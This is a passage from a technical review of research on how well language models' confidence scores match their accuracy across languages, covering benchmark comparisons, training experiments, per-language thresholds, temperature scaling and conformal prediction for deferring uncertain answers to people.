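The models also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. In English, LLaMA3's average confidence on MMMLU was 59% and its accuracy was 61%. In the other languages, its average confidence was 34.5% and its accuracy was 41.2%, so it was underconfident by about 7 points. Aya, which was designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. Its average confidence was 77%, but it got about half of the questions right.

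Zhou and colleagues suggest that LLaMA3's developers concentrated on English in the later stages of training, while Aya's aimed to cover many languages and paid less attention to calibration. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. They also need different corrections. A single adjustment fitted to all languages at once cut Aya's ECE from 24% to 15% but left LLaMA3's at about 23%.

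The reported size of LLaMA3's gap is open to doubt. In Bengali, for example, its average confidence was 34.6% and its accuracy 35.2%, yet the reported ECE is 24.9%. These figures are consistent only if overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others, with errors averaging about 25 points. That would be surprising, because confidence averaged 36% for right answers and 34% for wrong ones. Other measurements also show that LLaMA3 is worse calibrated outside English, but by 5 to 7 points instead of 18. They include Belebele, where ECE was 4.0% in English and 10.9% on average, and two other ways of scoring a smaller set of MMMLU questions.

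The direction of miscalibration can also change with the task. Zhou and colleagues gave LLaMA3 a general-knowledge test and a school mathematics test, in which it had to write its own answers, and measured its confidence in four ways. Averaged over the four measures, ECE was 18% in English and 35% in other languages on the general-knowledge test, and 15% and 30% on the mathematics test. In Japanese, LLaMA3 was underconfident by 19 points on MMMLU. But on the general-knowledge test, it got 18% of the Japanese questions right and had an ECE of 45% based on its token probabilities. Underconfidence can account for at most 18 points of that error, so most of it must be overconfidence.

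One of the four methods, which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, showed almost no gap in mathematics (11.0% in English and 12.6% in other languages). The researchers suspect that its scores mostly reflected the English wording of that question. Yeom and colleagues tested the effect of the wording directly in ten small models by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the language of the instruction asking whether it was correct. This moved average ECE by up to 4 points. In an extreme case, the same correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

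### A lower error in the worse-served language

A low ECE in a language does not mean that the model serves its speakers well. On MMMLU, LLaMA3 has a lower ECE in Yoruba than in French:

| LLaMA3 on MMMLU | French | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| Brier score | 0.228 | 0.194 |
| Accuracy | 51.3% | 27.4% |
| AUROC | 71.4% | 58.0% |
| Average confidence | 41.5% | 29.4% |
| Average confidence, right answers | 47.4% | 31.5% |
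| Average confidence, wrong answers | 35.3% | 28.7% |

With four options, an accuracy of 27.4% is hardly better than guessing, and with 1,000 questions the difference from 25% could be chance. A model that can't distinguish the options will tend to give each a probability of about 25%. Its answers will also be right about 25% of the time, so it is calibrated despite being no more accurate than guessing. In French, LLaMA3 is much more accurate but underconfident, which raises its ECE.

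The Brier score also favours Yoruba, because the part that depends only on accuracy is smaller at 27% accuracy (Yoruba) than at 51% (French). A model that always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence would score 0.250 in French and 0.199 in Yoruba. LLaMA3 improves on those scores by 9% in French and only 2% in Yoruba.

If a service accepted only answers with more than 50% confidence, it would accept about 208 right answers per 1,000 questions in French and about 17 in Yoruba. Yet an evaluator who used only ECE would rate Yoruba as the better-served language. To avoid this mistake, evaluators also have to check accuracy and AUROC.

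On Belebele, calibration error was also low in many languages where accuracy was low. LLaMA3's ECE was 2.1% in Lao, where it got 32.5% of the questions right, and 9.9% in French, where it got 86.2% right. In all 30 language variants where accuracy was between 25% and 40%, ECE was below 7%, compared with the average of 10.9%. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes a similar case, in which recalibration removed most of the calibration error of Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, but left 98% of its answers to the Arabic questions with a confidence close to chance level.

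### Language or difficulty?

The gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the language, because models tend to be overconfident on hard questions in English too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of English questions. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%, but the models were overconfident mainly on the hard sets and underconfident on some of the easy ones.

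To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could check these probabilities against American life tables. From the 1-year range to the 20-year range, average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, much less than the true probability, which rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

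If confidence behaves this way in general, a model will look more overconfident in any language it knows less well, even if the language itself has no effect on its confidence. Some multilingual results fit this pattern. Du and colleagues found that the accuracy of 25 decision models was 3.5 points lower outside English, while their confidence was only 1.8 points lower. LLaMA3's results also fit if English is excluded. Its underconfidence averaged 9.5 points in the ten other languages where it was most accurate and about zero in the four where it was least accurate.

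The difficulty explanation does not fit LLaMA3's results in English. English is the model's easiest language, so the model should be most underconfident there, but its confidence was only 2.5 points below its accuracy. Accuracy was 20 points lower in the other languages than in English, and confidence was 24 points lower, whereas under the difficulty explanation confidence should have fallen less than accuracy.

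Comparing languages in which a model is about equally accurate is a better test because it keeps difficulty roughly constant. Qwen2.5 answered about a third of the questions correctly in Japanese, Bengali and Hindi, but its ECE was 6.7% in Japanese, 26.7% in Bengali and 28.7% in Hindi. Aya was 47% accurate in Japanese and 45% in Korean, but its ECE was 16.3% in Japanese and 32.1% in Korean. The Brier scores differ in the same direction, so the differences in ECE are not an artefact of how the researchers binned the answers. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from how much the model trained on each language or how it splits each script into tokens.

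Difficulty may explain more of the gap in AUROC. When a model guesses, its confidence doesn't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, so AUROC tends to fall as questions get harder. LLaMA3's AUROC was 71–72% in the four languages other than English where it got more than half of the questions right, and 61% or less in the four where it got fewer than 36% right.

### Newer and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and small open models, which are well behind the systems that most people now use. Greater size did not help in the one large model that Zhou and colleagues tested. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA had an average ECE of 23.5% across the MMMLU languages, compared with 22.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. (Confidence read from a layer shortly before the last was better calibrated in both.)

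One newer set of models shows little calibration gap between languages. *Zuse* (2026) presents decision models and tests them in 26 languages on Belebele and a parallel topic-classification set. The difference between average confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across languages, barely above the roughly 1.4 expected from sampling noise alone. The type of task mattered much more, and the paper concludes that a new task needs its own calibration, while a new language on a known task needs less. However, the models were built specifically for European languages, so the result is weak evidence about Swahili or Yoruba.

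Studies have measured the leading closed models' accuracy across languages and their confidence, but hardly any combine the two. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 25 questions from an international school test in 43 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, both models got about 96% right overall, and neither fell below 88% in any language. The study did not measure confidence, but a model that is right 96% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 4 points on average. The 43 languages do not include Swahili, Yoruba or Bengali, though, and overconfidence could be larger on harder questions.

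Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, measured stated confidence on much harder questions. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions about local culture and history in 11 languages. Expected calibration error was 34.1% for GPT-5.2 and 39.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most models were right only 20–50% of the time even when they stated more than 90% confidence. But these figures pool all the languages, and each language has different questions, so they can't show whether calibration was worse outside English. The English questions were also hard, with GPT-5.2 scoring 51% on them, compared with 45% overall.

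Most parallel question sets are translated from English, which may favour English. *MlingConf* (2024) compared confidence estimates in five languages and found that they were best in English for general questions, but best in the local language for questions tied to that language. Translated questions can therefore overstate the gap with English for someone who asks in Thai about Thailand. A good test of the current leading models would record confidence separately in each language and use both a parallel set and a locally written set, each hard enough for the models to get a fair number of questions wrong.

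## Training experiments on the causes of the language gap

Experiments can help identify why calibration differs between languages by changing one thing, such as the training data or the language in which a model reasons, and measuring confidence again. Benchmark comparisons can't show the cause because the models they compare differ in many ways at once.

### Instruction tuning

After pretraining a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, developers usually train it on examples of instructions with good replies, a step called instruction tuning. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how this step affects calibration in languages missing from the examples. They tuned three pretrained models on mainly English instruction sets such as OpenHermes and Tulu 3, and compared the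 models' results on GlobalMMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 42 languages, before and after tuning.

Yoruba did not appear in the tuning data. After tuning, the models were more confident in their Yoruba answers but no more accurate. The averages over all 42 languages show a similar pattern (the last column is for a modified form of training, explained below):

| Model and tuning data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
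|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

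Each row compares a model with its own earlier version, so this is good evidence that instruction tuning can cause overconfidence in a language that is not in its training data. ECE rose by 13 to 27 points in Gemma2-2B, the smallest model, but by only 1 to 5 points in the other two.

The finding that accuracy hardly improves is also less general than the paper's abstract implies. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question, tuning raised average accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Mistral's ECE on that test fell from 15.0% to about 13%.

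The experiment explains overconfidence outside English better than it explains the gap between English and other languages. Huang and colleagues found that calibration got worse in every language, including English, but the gap widens only if calibration worsens more in other languages than in English. The tuning sets were also all mainly English, so the experiment doesn't show whether a set with plenty of Yoruba would have harmed calibration less.

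### Label smoothing

Ordinary training rewards certainty. For each token in a training example, the loss is $-\log P(\text{right token})$, which keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. Label smoothing changes the target so that complete certainty is no longer the best outcome. With $K$ possible tokens and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the target probability for token $k$ is

$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\delta_k + \frac{\beta}{K},$$

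where $\delta_k$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. The loss becomes $-\sum_k q_k \log P(k)$, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.1. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the best probability for the right token is then almost exactly 90%, and going higher increases the loss.

With smoothing, Gemma2-2B's ECE after tuning on OpenHermes was 4.4% instead of 31.7%, and its accuracy dropped by only 0.2 points. The method needs no data in low-resource languages such as Yoruba, presumably because the overconfidence it reduces isn't specific to a language. It helped less on MMLU-ProX, where Llama's ECE fell from 15.9% to 15.3% with OpenHermes and from 16.3% to 14.8% with Tulu 3.

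The smoothed models' low ECE is not very impressive by itself, for the same reason as LLaMA3's low ECE in Yoruba. Gemma2-2B still got only 37% of four-option questions right, and smoothing mostly returned its confidence to about the level it had before tuning. The main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether smoothing helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence from earlier layers

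A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA3, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a probability. Zhou and colleagues applied the same final conversion to every layer. If $h_\ell$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the matrix that turns a state into a score for each token, the confidence at that layer is

$$\text{Conf}_\ell = \bigl[\text{softmax}(W h_\ell)\bigr]_{\hat{y}}.$$

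Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's final answer. The answer, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same whichever layer is used to compute the confidence.

In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best between layer 24 and the last layer, then got worse. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer cut ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi but slightly raised it in English.

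Zhou and colleagues turned this into a method called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language, it uses labelled questions to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one, then averages their probabilities. An optional further step, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve that converts each score into the accuracy observed at that score. On separate MMMLU questions, the results were:

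| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3% | 71.4% | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| Average of good layers, same for all languages | 11.8% | 73.9% | 13.1% | 68.6% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 72.9% | 11.4% | 68.4% |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 69.1% | 3.5% | 67.1% |

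About two-thirds of LACE's improvement in LLaMA3 came from using earlier layers at all, and the rest from choosing them separately for each language. LLaMA3's AUROC also rose by about 9 points, which no order-preserving correction of the last layer could achieve, while Aya's barely changed. The last row somewhat overstates LACE's advantage, because LACE's final correction used each language's own labels, while the comparable correction of the last layer was the same for all languages. The last-layer correction alone lowered Aya's ECE to 9.2%.

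LLaMA3's last-layer figures may also exaggerate the gain. Its average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese, but if the four options shared all the probability, the top one would have at least 25%. Some of the probability must therefore have gone to tokens that weren't answer options, so the low confidence may partly reflect uncertainty about the answer's format. This could also explain why LLaMA3 looked underconfident outside English, whereas Huang and colleagues, who divided all the probability among the options, found overconfidence in tuned versions of the same base model. The layer pattern seems more reliable, since Zhou and colleagues also found it when they scored the questions in two other ways.

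The pattern also appeared when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. On a school mathematics test, LACE cut ECE from 38.4% to 19.3% in languages other than English but raised it from 14.8% to 18.1% in English, so part of the gap closed because calibration in English got worse. An operator could avoid that by keeping the last layer for English. On a general-knowledge test, ECE outside English fell much less, from 25.7% to 21.1%.

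### A confidence probe trained in French

LACE needs labelled answers in every language it serves. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tried to do without them by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. The probe takes a weighted average of the states at all layers and converts it into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Bigl(v^\top \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Bigr).$$

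Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, the direction $v$ and the constant $b$, but doesn't change the language model. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe on answers in French and tested it on five languages it had not seen. For comparison, they also trained a separate probe in each of those languages. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on exam questions that the researchers had converted from multiple-choice to open-ended. The probe took the model's state at the end of its answer as input.

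| | French | Spanish | English | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 27% | 26% | 40% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| AUROC, French probe | 78% | 74% | 72% | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| AUROC, probe trained in the language | 78% | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| ECE, French probe | 16% | 21% | 24% | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| ECE, probe trained in the language | 16% | 17% | 19% | 16% | 14% | 16% |

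The French probe ranked answers fairly well in every language, so at least part of the signal must be shared between languages. Transfer was less reliable on a second set of general-knowledge questions, where the French probe had an AUROC of 82% in Spanish but only 64% in Japanese, compared with 87% for a probe trained in Japanese.

Calibration transferred badly. Kyriakou and colleagues report that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance, while calibration depends more on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages. But differences in accuracy don't fully explain the calibration error. Qwen3 was right 27% of the time in French and 22% in Russian. That difference alone would have added at most about 5 points to the French probe's ECE, which was 26 points higher in Russian. The probe's scores must also have shifted for some other reason, and an operator would need some labelled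 Russian answers to notice.

The probes trained in each of the six languages had AUROCs between 76% and 80%, and English had the lowest. The model's internal state therefore seems to carry about as much information about an answer's correctness in Japanese as in English. This suggests that, at least in these languages, the gap arises when the model turns its internal state into output probabilities. None of the six is a low-resource language, and the internal state may contain less of this information in one that is, such as Yoruba.

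Kyriakou and colleagues also removed layers from the average to see which mattered. The probe got worse without the middle layers, but removing some late layers improved it in unseen languages. This supports Zhou and colleagues' finding that the last layers add something language-specific, although Zhou and colleagues found the best calibration later in the model.

### Reasoning in English

A simpler intervention is to change the language the model reasons in. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, with the model writing out its reasoning before answering. Telling the model to reason in English, while leaving the questions in a low-resource language, made the estimates much better and closed the gap with high-resource languages.

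This is strong evidence that the language of the reasoning matters, because the questions stayed the same. Alfarano and colleagues also infer that models largely understand low-resource languages and that the difficulty is in generating text in them. That is plausible, since a model that couldn't understand a question would gain little from reasoning about it in English. But English reasoning may also help a model understand a question by translating it first, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate understanding from generation.

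Models sometimes fail to understand the question. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning expressed doubt about the wording of a Swahili question and went through several interpretations. The model's final answer was confident and didn't mention the doubt, so a user who saw only that answer would not know that the model might have misread the question.

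Languages other than English may also help. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 and two other models comment on their own answers in several languages related to that of the question, then decide whether to withhold the answer. This improved the accuracy of those decisions by up to 9.2% in low-resource languages. The models are old, and newer ones might gain more from English.

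Alfarano and colleagues also found that uncertainty measures based on token probabilities worked best in smaller models, while asking the model to state its confidence worked best in larger ones. The layer and probe experiments mostly used models with about 8 billion parameters, so their results may not reflect what users of larger models see.

### What 81 fine-tuning runs changed

Du and colleagues ran the most systematic training experiment, with larger and newer models. They fine-tuned three base models of 27 to 31 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Qwen3.5) to answer decision questions, varying the training data and method across 81 runs. Most runs used 24,000 training items and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed.

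The table compares the models before this training, after training on English items alone, and after training on items that were half in English and half in 13 other languages. "Extra overconfidence" is how much further confidence exceeds accuracy in those 13 languages, on average, than in English.

| Base model | Training data | Extra overconfidence | Accuracy loss in Tamil | Accuracy loss in Swahili |
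|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | none | 3.0 points | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
| | English | 2.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| | multilingual | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.8 | none | 2.5 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| | English | 0.9 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| | multilingual | 1.0 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | none | 2.5 | 16.3 | 10.6 |
| | English | 1.2 | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| | multilingual | 1.8 | 12.5 | 9.2 |

Before any decision training, all three models were less accurate and more overconfident outside English. Gemma 4 was almost equally confident in every language even though its accuracy varied. English training reduced the extra overconfidence in other languages. In both Qwen models the reduction was larger than the 1 point that Du and colleagues treat as noise, while in Gemma 4 it was slightly smaller than that. Training also cut Gemma 4's average ECE outside English from 17.1% to about 10%.

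Instruction tuning had the opposite effect on Gemma2-2B, probably because it teaches a model to write replies, whereas decision training directly penalises wrong probabilities on the same kind of question as the test. The effect of fine-tuning on calibration varies, even when all the data are in English.

Training on English data also improved some skills in Tamil. When Du and colleagues added English mathematics items to Qwen3.8's training, its accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 55.7% to 84.3%, even though the training included no Tamil mathematics items. Its accuracy at judging when to call a software tool rose from 70.7% to 91.3%. But English toxicity items didn't help in Tamil, and English items on judging whether a text is relevant to a search lowered accuracy on that task in Tamil from 93.7% to 67.0%. Accuracy in English stayed within 3 points of its earlier level, so a developer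 who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

Training on a few thousand items in the weak language reduced the loss where it was large. Replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 English items with Tamil ones cut Qwen3.8's Tamil loss from 19.6 points to 13.9, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 11.9. In Swahili, the loss fell from 11.9 points to 9.2 and then 8.7. The choice of tasks for the Tamil items made little difference. Gemma 4, which had lost little in Tamil, didn't improve measurably in any language.

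The remaining loss depended on the base model. No mix of data brought Qwen3.8's Tamil loss below about 12 points, and training all of the weights was no better than using LoRA. Du and colleagues describe this as a floor set by the base model, which may be too strong. Two published decision models built on Qwen3.5 lose only 4.6 points in Tamil on average, although the researchers' own runs on the same base still lost 9.6 points with twelve times the usual data. The developers of those two models evidently found a way to reduce the loss further, but they haven't disclosed their training data.

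These improvements were in accuracy, and multilingual data didn't consistently reduce the extra overconfidence compared with English data. Label smoothing didn't help either. In one comparison on Gemma 4, extra overconfidence was 1.8 points with smoothing and 1.1 without, a difference small enough to be noise. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' success with smoothing, because lowering confidence equally in all languages can reduce ECE in each one and leave the difference between them unchanged.

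### Is English-centred alignment to blame?

Alignment here means the training that follows pretraining, including instruction tuning and training on people's preferences between replies. Zhou and colleagues suspect that alignment, which is mostly in English for models such as LLaMA3, adapts the last layer to English and makes its confidence scores less reliable in other languages. They note that alignment acts most directly on the model's output, that the middle layers treat languages more alike, and that the models with the most English-centred alignment have the largest calibration gaps. They say only that the evidence is "consistent with" this explanation.

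The layer result is also consistent with other explanations. A model pretrained mainly on English text could develop an English-centred last layer before alignment begins. Aya doesn't fit the theory well, because its developers trained it for many languages and its best-calibrated layers still come before the last one. All eight model families in the study share that pattern, despite their different training. The experiment varies only the layer from which confidence is taken, so it can locate the problem but can't show which stage of training caused it.

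A direct test would be to align two copies of one pretrained model, one with English instructions and the other with translations of them, and compare the gap in each. The training runs by Du and colleagues are the closest to this test, and their results are evidence against the theory. The gap existed before decision training, English-only training narrowed it, and adding other languages made no consistent difference. Du and colleagues attribute the large accuracy losses in Tamil to pretraining, but that holds only if their starting models had not already been instruction-tuned, since instruction tuning is itself a form of alignment.

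The decision models were also overconfident outside English, while the theory was designed to explain LLaMA3, which appeared underconfident. English-centred alignment could still be part of the explanation for commercial chatbots, since their alignment is longer and broader than decision training. The evidence that pretraining causes the language gap is stronger for accuracy than for calibration. Du and colleagues analysed 25 published models and found that the language and the base model accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy loss but only 62% of the variation in extra overconfidence. Differences between models built on the same base accounted for another 22% of the variation in extra overconfidence. Training after pretraining therefore probably affects a model's calibration across languages, even if the use of English isn't the main reason.

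## Tests of confidence thresholds applied across languages

An operator who can't retrain a model still has to choose the confidence threshold above which software acts on the model's answers. The easiest choice is to set one threshold on English examples, or on pooled examples from all languages, and use it for every language. Several studies from late 2026 tested how well this works for people who write in languages other than English.

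### An English threshold in 13 other languages

Du and colleagues tested 25 of the 27 top-ranked open-weight models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard for decision models that has public tests only in English. They used parallel items in 14 languages, on tasks ranging from school subjects to choosing a software tool. For each model, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the same items in the other languages. The table gives averages over the 25 models for some of the languages.

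| | Accuracy, compared with English | Confidence, compared with English | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Acceptance rate, own threshold for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% | 85% |
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% | 79% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 80% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 72% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72% |
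| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% | 71% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 67% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 62% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so the English threshold let through more mistakes than intended. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%.

A stricter threshold restores 95% accuracy among accepted answers in Tamil, but it also sends more correct answers to a person. With the English threshold, a model accepts about 80 of every 100 Tamil answers, and 8 of those are wrong. A threshold set for Tamil reduces this to 60 accepted and 3 wrong, so 20 more answers go to a person, 15 of which were right. So many correct answers are sent on partly because confidence ranks answers less well in Tamil, where AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 89.5% for the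 same items in English.

These averages cover many tasks, but an operator usually sets a threshold for just one. On reasoning tasks, the models were barely more overconfident in other languages than in English. On content-safety tasks in Swahili, the difference was 11.6 points. The averages also probably understate the problem, because about a fifth of the non-English items were the researchers' own machine translations, which proved easier than human translations.

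The base model matters a lot in some languages. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost 3 to 6. Their overconfidence in Tamil also rose more, by 5.3 points compared with 1.5 for models built on Gemma 4. The 90.0% for Tamil is therefore probably an average of two quite different results. For one developer that used both bases, accuracy in Tamil fell 15.0 points on Qwen3.8 and 3.0 on Gemma 4. That developer's Gemma 4 model ranked 17th on the English leaderboard but was the most accurate of all 25 models across the 14 languages.

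An earlier paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), found more generally that letting a model answer only when it is confident can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, dropping the less confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On a set of celebrity photos, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model's most confident answers there were the most likely to be wrong.

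The groups Jones and colleagues studied were cases in which a misleading cue fails, such as patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube, so the result may not carry over to languages. In the decision models, the gap between English and Tamil narrowed from 7.8 points over all answers to 5.0 among accepted ones. Jones and colleagues also found that raising the threshold helped every group when they had first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. This is another reason to choose a base model that is strong in the languages it will be used for.

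### Recalibrating each language

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a model's confidence without retraining it. If the model gives option $k$ the probability $p_k$, the corrected probability is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 gives 75% and 25%. The operator picks $T$ using labelled examples, usually choosing the value that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

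Du and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model in each language on 500 labelled items. On other items, average ECE in the 13 languages fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, and the average overconfidence of 2.7 points disappeared. A temperature fitted on English items lowered ECE only to 3.8% and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points in the other languages.

These ECE figures miss part of the error because they pool all the tasks within a language. Overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another, just as English and Swahili cancelled in the worked example. Du and colleagues computed ECE separately for each task and averaged the results, which gave 7.2% in English and 9.5% in Swahili and Tamil before any correction. With the tasks pooled, English looks worse than the other languages, at 5.2% compared with 4.1%. One temperature per language can't correct errors that differ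 between tasks.

For the two models built on Qwen3.5, the correction made calibration worse, raising pooled ECE from 4.8% to 8.9%. A temperature of 1 would have left ECE unchanged, so the fitting must have optimised something else. An operator should therefore test a correction on examples that weren't used to fit it before using it.

Temperature scaling does not avoid the low acceptance rate in Tamil either. On questions with two options, it ranks answers in the same order of confidence as before, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. At a temperature of 2, for example, a threshold of 90% on the corrected confidence accepts the same answers as a threshold of 98.8% on the original confidence.

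In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested how well Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, classified sentences by sentiment or emotion in Indonesian and in regional languages of Indonesia such as Javanese and Buginese. The researchers had predicted a higher expected calibration error (ECE) in the regional languages. On the two sentiment datasets, it was instead 2.0 and 3.6 points lower than in Indonesian, and on the emotion dataset the difference was within sampling error.

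Fadli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a threshold tuned on Indonesian will remove fewer errors in the regional languages, because Jev's confidence is worse at ranking errors below correct answers in those languages. They measure ranking by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. This average also rises when a model is less accurate, so it is weaker evidence of poor ranking than the lower AUROC in Tamil.

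### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction starts from the error rate an operator is willing to tolerate and derives the threshold from labelled examples. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Coverage is how often that set contains the true answer. With a target error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ labelled examples that the model didn't train on, the steps are:

1. For each example, compute the score $s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
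2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the $k$-th smallest score as the cutoff $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, put every answer with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$ into the set.

With 100 examples and a 10% error target, $101 \times 0.9 = 90.9$, so the cutoff is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For example, if the model gives a news article a 62% chance of being about sport, 33% politics and 5% health, the set contains sport and politics.

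The method works because a new input's score, when ranked with the scores of the 100 labelled inputs, is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. The set contains the true answer if the score lands in the first 91 places, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds however bad the model is, though a worse model tends to produce larger sets. The method requires new inputs to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

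If the labelled examples come from many languages, the guarantee holds only on average over that mix. To get a guarantee for each language, the operator repeats the steps separately with each language's examples. The coverage bounds in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) show that separate cutoffs remove the error from pooling different groups, but increase a term that depends on sample size from $1/(n+1)$ to $1/(n_k+1)$, where $n$ is the total number of examples and $n_k$ is the number from group $k$. With 16 languages and 100 examples of each, that term grows from 0.06 to about 1 percentage point, which is small compared with the pooling errors that researchers have found.

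### Deferral in African languages

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, compared pooled and separate thresholds on news articles in 16 languages used in Africa and on tweets in 14. They used a simple classifier, based on counts of words and character sequences, that can run on an ordinary computer. It had to assign a topic to each article and a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) to each tweet. If the conformal set contained exactly one label, the system applied it. Otherwise it deferred the text to a person.

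With a pooled threshold and a 90% target, coverage for news was 90.2% overall, but 77.5% in Somali and 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. Separate thresholds for each language brought coverage in every news language to between 89.1% and 91.0%. In Somali, this meant deferring 42.9% of articles to human review instead of 9.5%. For news as a whole, deferral rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%, and for tweets it fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.4%. Separate thresholds therefore mostly moved human review to the languages where more of it was needed.

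Vangala and Vangala describe the guarantee as a promise that at most 10% of all inputs will receive a wrong automatic label. The share of wrong automatic labels is the acceptance rate multiplied by the error rate among accepted inputs, which can be worked out from their results:

| | Labelled automatically | Right among those | Wrong automatic labels, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali news, pooled threshold | 90.5% | 79.5% | 18.6% |
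| Somali news, own threshold | 57.1% | 94.4% | 3.2% |
| Oromo tweets, pooled threshold | 9.3% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
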